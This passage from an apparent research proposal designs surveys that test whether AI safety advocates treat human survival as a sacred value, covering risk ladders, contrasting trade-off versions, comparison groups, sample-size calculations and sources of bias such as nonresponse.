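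| Added risk of extinction | Expected lives lost, counting the living | Expected lives lost, counting future people | Who should still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 100 trillion | Everyone |
| One in a million | 8,200 | 10 billion | All but the calculator who counts the living |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million | All but the calculator who counts the living |
| One in a trillion | Fewer than 1 | 10,000 | Those who hold survival sacred or object to AI itself |
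| None | 0 | 0 | Those who object to AI itself |

Only the step to one in a trillion separates absolutists from calculators who count future people. But nobody can picture such a small number. If people treat it as zero, as Baron and Leshner suspected, someone who accepts the offer at this step may still hold survival sacred. A refusal is more informative, provided the person believed the figure.

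Bartels and Medin found that the format of a question can change how absolute people seem. Half the participants should therefore state the highest risk they would accept before seeing any numbers, and the other half should go through the steps. Some of the second half should start at 1% and others at zero, in case the first figure influences later answers.

#### Changing what is on the other side

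People with a sacred value refuse only some trades, so different participants should see different benefits. Some could be offered the $8.2 trillion and others medical progress that saves 820,000 lives, which is worth the same at Jones's figure of $10 million per life. If people refuse the money much more often than the lives, they may be treating the money as a taboo trade-off, or they might just value a life at more than $10 million. Testing a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction would help distinguish these explanations, because either benefit is then worth far more than the expected loss and someone who weighs costs and benefits should accept both.

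In another version, the AI system adds some risk of extinction by AI but removes twice as much risk of extinction by engineered plague. Anyone who only weighs outcomes should accept this at every step, since the total risk falls. A refusal would suggest a rule against endangering humanity, which could be either a sacred value or a side constraint.

A test for objections about consent would have half the participants read that a company will decide alone, and the other half read that every adult alive has voted for the system, knowing the risk. The vote has to be unanimous because a majority vote would leave some people exposed against their will. If far fewer participants refused under unanimous consent, most refusals in the company version would have been about who decides.

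#### Rating the person who considers the offer

Measuring outrage requires a separate experiment, modelled on Tetlock's study of a hospital administrator. Participants would read about an official who turns down the offer, immediately in one version and after considering it for three weeks in the other. They would rate how angry she makes them and how moral she is, and say whether she should keep her job.

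The official reaches the same conclusion in both versions, so her conclusion cannot explain lower ratings for the slow one. A dislike of slow officials could also explain them, so other participants should read about an official who takes three weeks to decide on an ordinary contract. Further versions would weigh the extinction risk against money or a second extinction risk, to test whether the results follow the pattern of the hospital experiment.

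### Whom to compare

The public is the obvious comparison group. If safety advocates refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk no more often than other people do, their refusals need no special explanation. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample were mostly young men, so a new study would have to match the public sample to the advocates on age, sex and education, or adjust for the differences.

A comparison with people committed to fast AI progress would show whether absolutism is particular to safety or common among people devoted to a cause. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, compared opponents and supporters of genetically modified food among 636 Germans. They asked opponents whether it should be banned however great the benefits and small the risks, and supporters whether it should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits.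 Opponents were significantly more absolutist, and were also more willing to donate to an organisation on their side.

The wording may account for part of this gap, since approving a technology no matter how dangerous it is sounds reckless, while banning one no matter how useful it is only sounds strict. A fairer comparable question about AI would ask supporters of fast progress whether they would accept a one-day delay if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If a day's delay means 170,000 deaths, it would save nearly 500 times that many lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today. Anyone who believed those figures and still refused would be treating speed as sacred.

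### How many people the study needs

Suppose that 30% of the public and 50% of safety advocates would refuse at the lowest non-zero risk. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

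The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power, 0.4 is the average of the two percentages, and 0.2 is the gap between them. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller differences need much larger samples. Detecting 40% against 50% would take 388 people in each group, while detecting 20% against 50% would take about 40.

Recruiting 93 safety advocates is realistic, since AE Studio recruited more than that, but 93 is enough to test only one version of the offer. If different people saw the money, medical and extinction versions, comparing safety advocates with the public on each would take 279 people from each group. Testing whether the versions affect the two groups differently would take roughly twice as many people per version. The steps of the ladder don't require more people, since one person can answer all of them.

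With so few people available, researchers would do best to start with the money version, because it is the only one that sets survival against an ordinary good. They could then show each participant the other versions, though the first answer may influence the later ones. They should also include policy staff, donors and campaigners, who may well answer differently from technical researchers.

### What could go wrong

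#### Participants who recognise the test

People who discuss rationality online may know this research, and anyone who has read Tetlock will recognize that the official is modelled on his hospital administrator. Participants who pride themselves on calculating may then name an acceptable risk because they think they ought to have one. Knowing the research probably makes people more likely to name a risk, so refusals from participants who know it would be more convincing than acceptances.

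Researchers could hide the offer among questions on other subjects, and ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. They could also attach a real decision to the offer, as Jauernig and colleagues did with donations. Asking people to predict their colleagues' answers would be a poor substitute, because AE Studio's respondents misjudged their own community.

#### Distrust of the researchers

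Safety advocates have reason to wonder how psychologists will use the results. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised the moralisation study, introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) by calling AI "despite all the hype and doom, normal technology". An advocate who expects AI to kill her children may conclude that he has already made up his mind about her, and she may also fear headlines comparing her to a religious fanatic.

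An opposite and equally plausible fear is that the median safety researcher would accept a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction in return for cheaper goods, and that a company could quote that figure in its own defence. Anonymity would not prevent this, because the company would be quoting the group's median, not one person's answer. A better remedy is to design the study jointly with safety researchers and people who favour fast progress, and to publish the questions and planned analysis before collecting answers. Everyone involved should agree in advance on which results would count as evidence of a sacred value.

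#### Scenarios nobody believes

Gray and Schein's objection about the premise applies fully to an AI system with a known one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone. Nobody knows how to measure such a risk, and a safety researcher may be unable to pretend that someone does. Participants should therefore say what risk they had in mind when they answered. If someone imagined a risk of one in a thousand, her refusal should be placed near the top of the ladder.

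Disbelieving the figures can itself be a sign of a protected value, so excluding everyone who disbelieved them could remove many of the people the study is looking for. The researchers should report results with and without these participants.

As another precaution, researchers could offer some participants the same benefit and risk from a physics experiment. A person who refuses the AI system but accepts the experiment either objects to something about AI or doesn't trust the figure she was given for it. Someone who refuses both is more likely to hold survival sacred.

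#### People who do not answer

The people most offended by a trade may refuse to take part in a study about it. Suppose that half of 1,000 safety advocates are absolutists, and that 20% of them reply, compared with 40% of the others. The researchers would get 100 answers from absolutists and 200 from the rest, and would report that a third of advocates are absolutists, which is 17 percentage points too low. That error is nearly as large as the smallest difference that a sample of 93 can detect, and recruiting more people in the same way would not reduce it.

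The first invitation should therefore describe the study only as a survey about technology and risk, which is true and gives nobody a reason to stay away. Researchers should then count everyone who quits the survey when offered the trade. Some will have run out of time, but if people quit more often when the trade is against money than when it is against lives, many were probably refusing to consider it.
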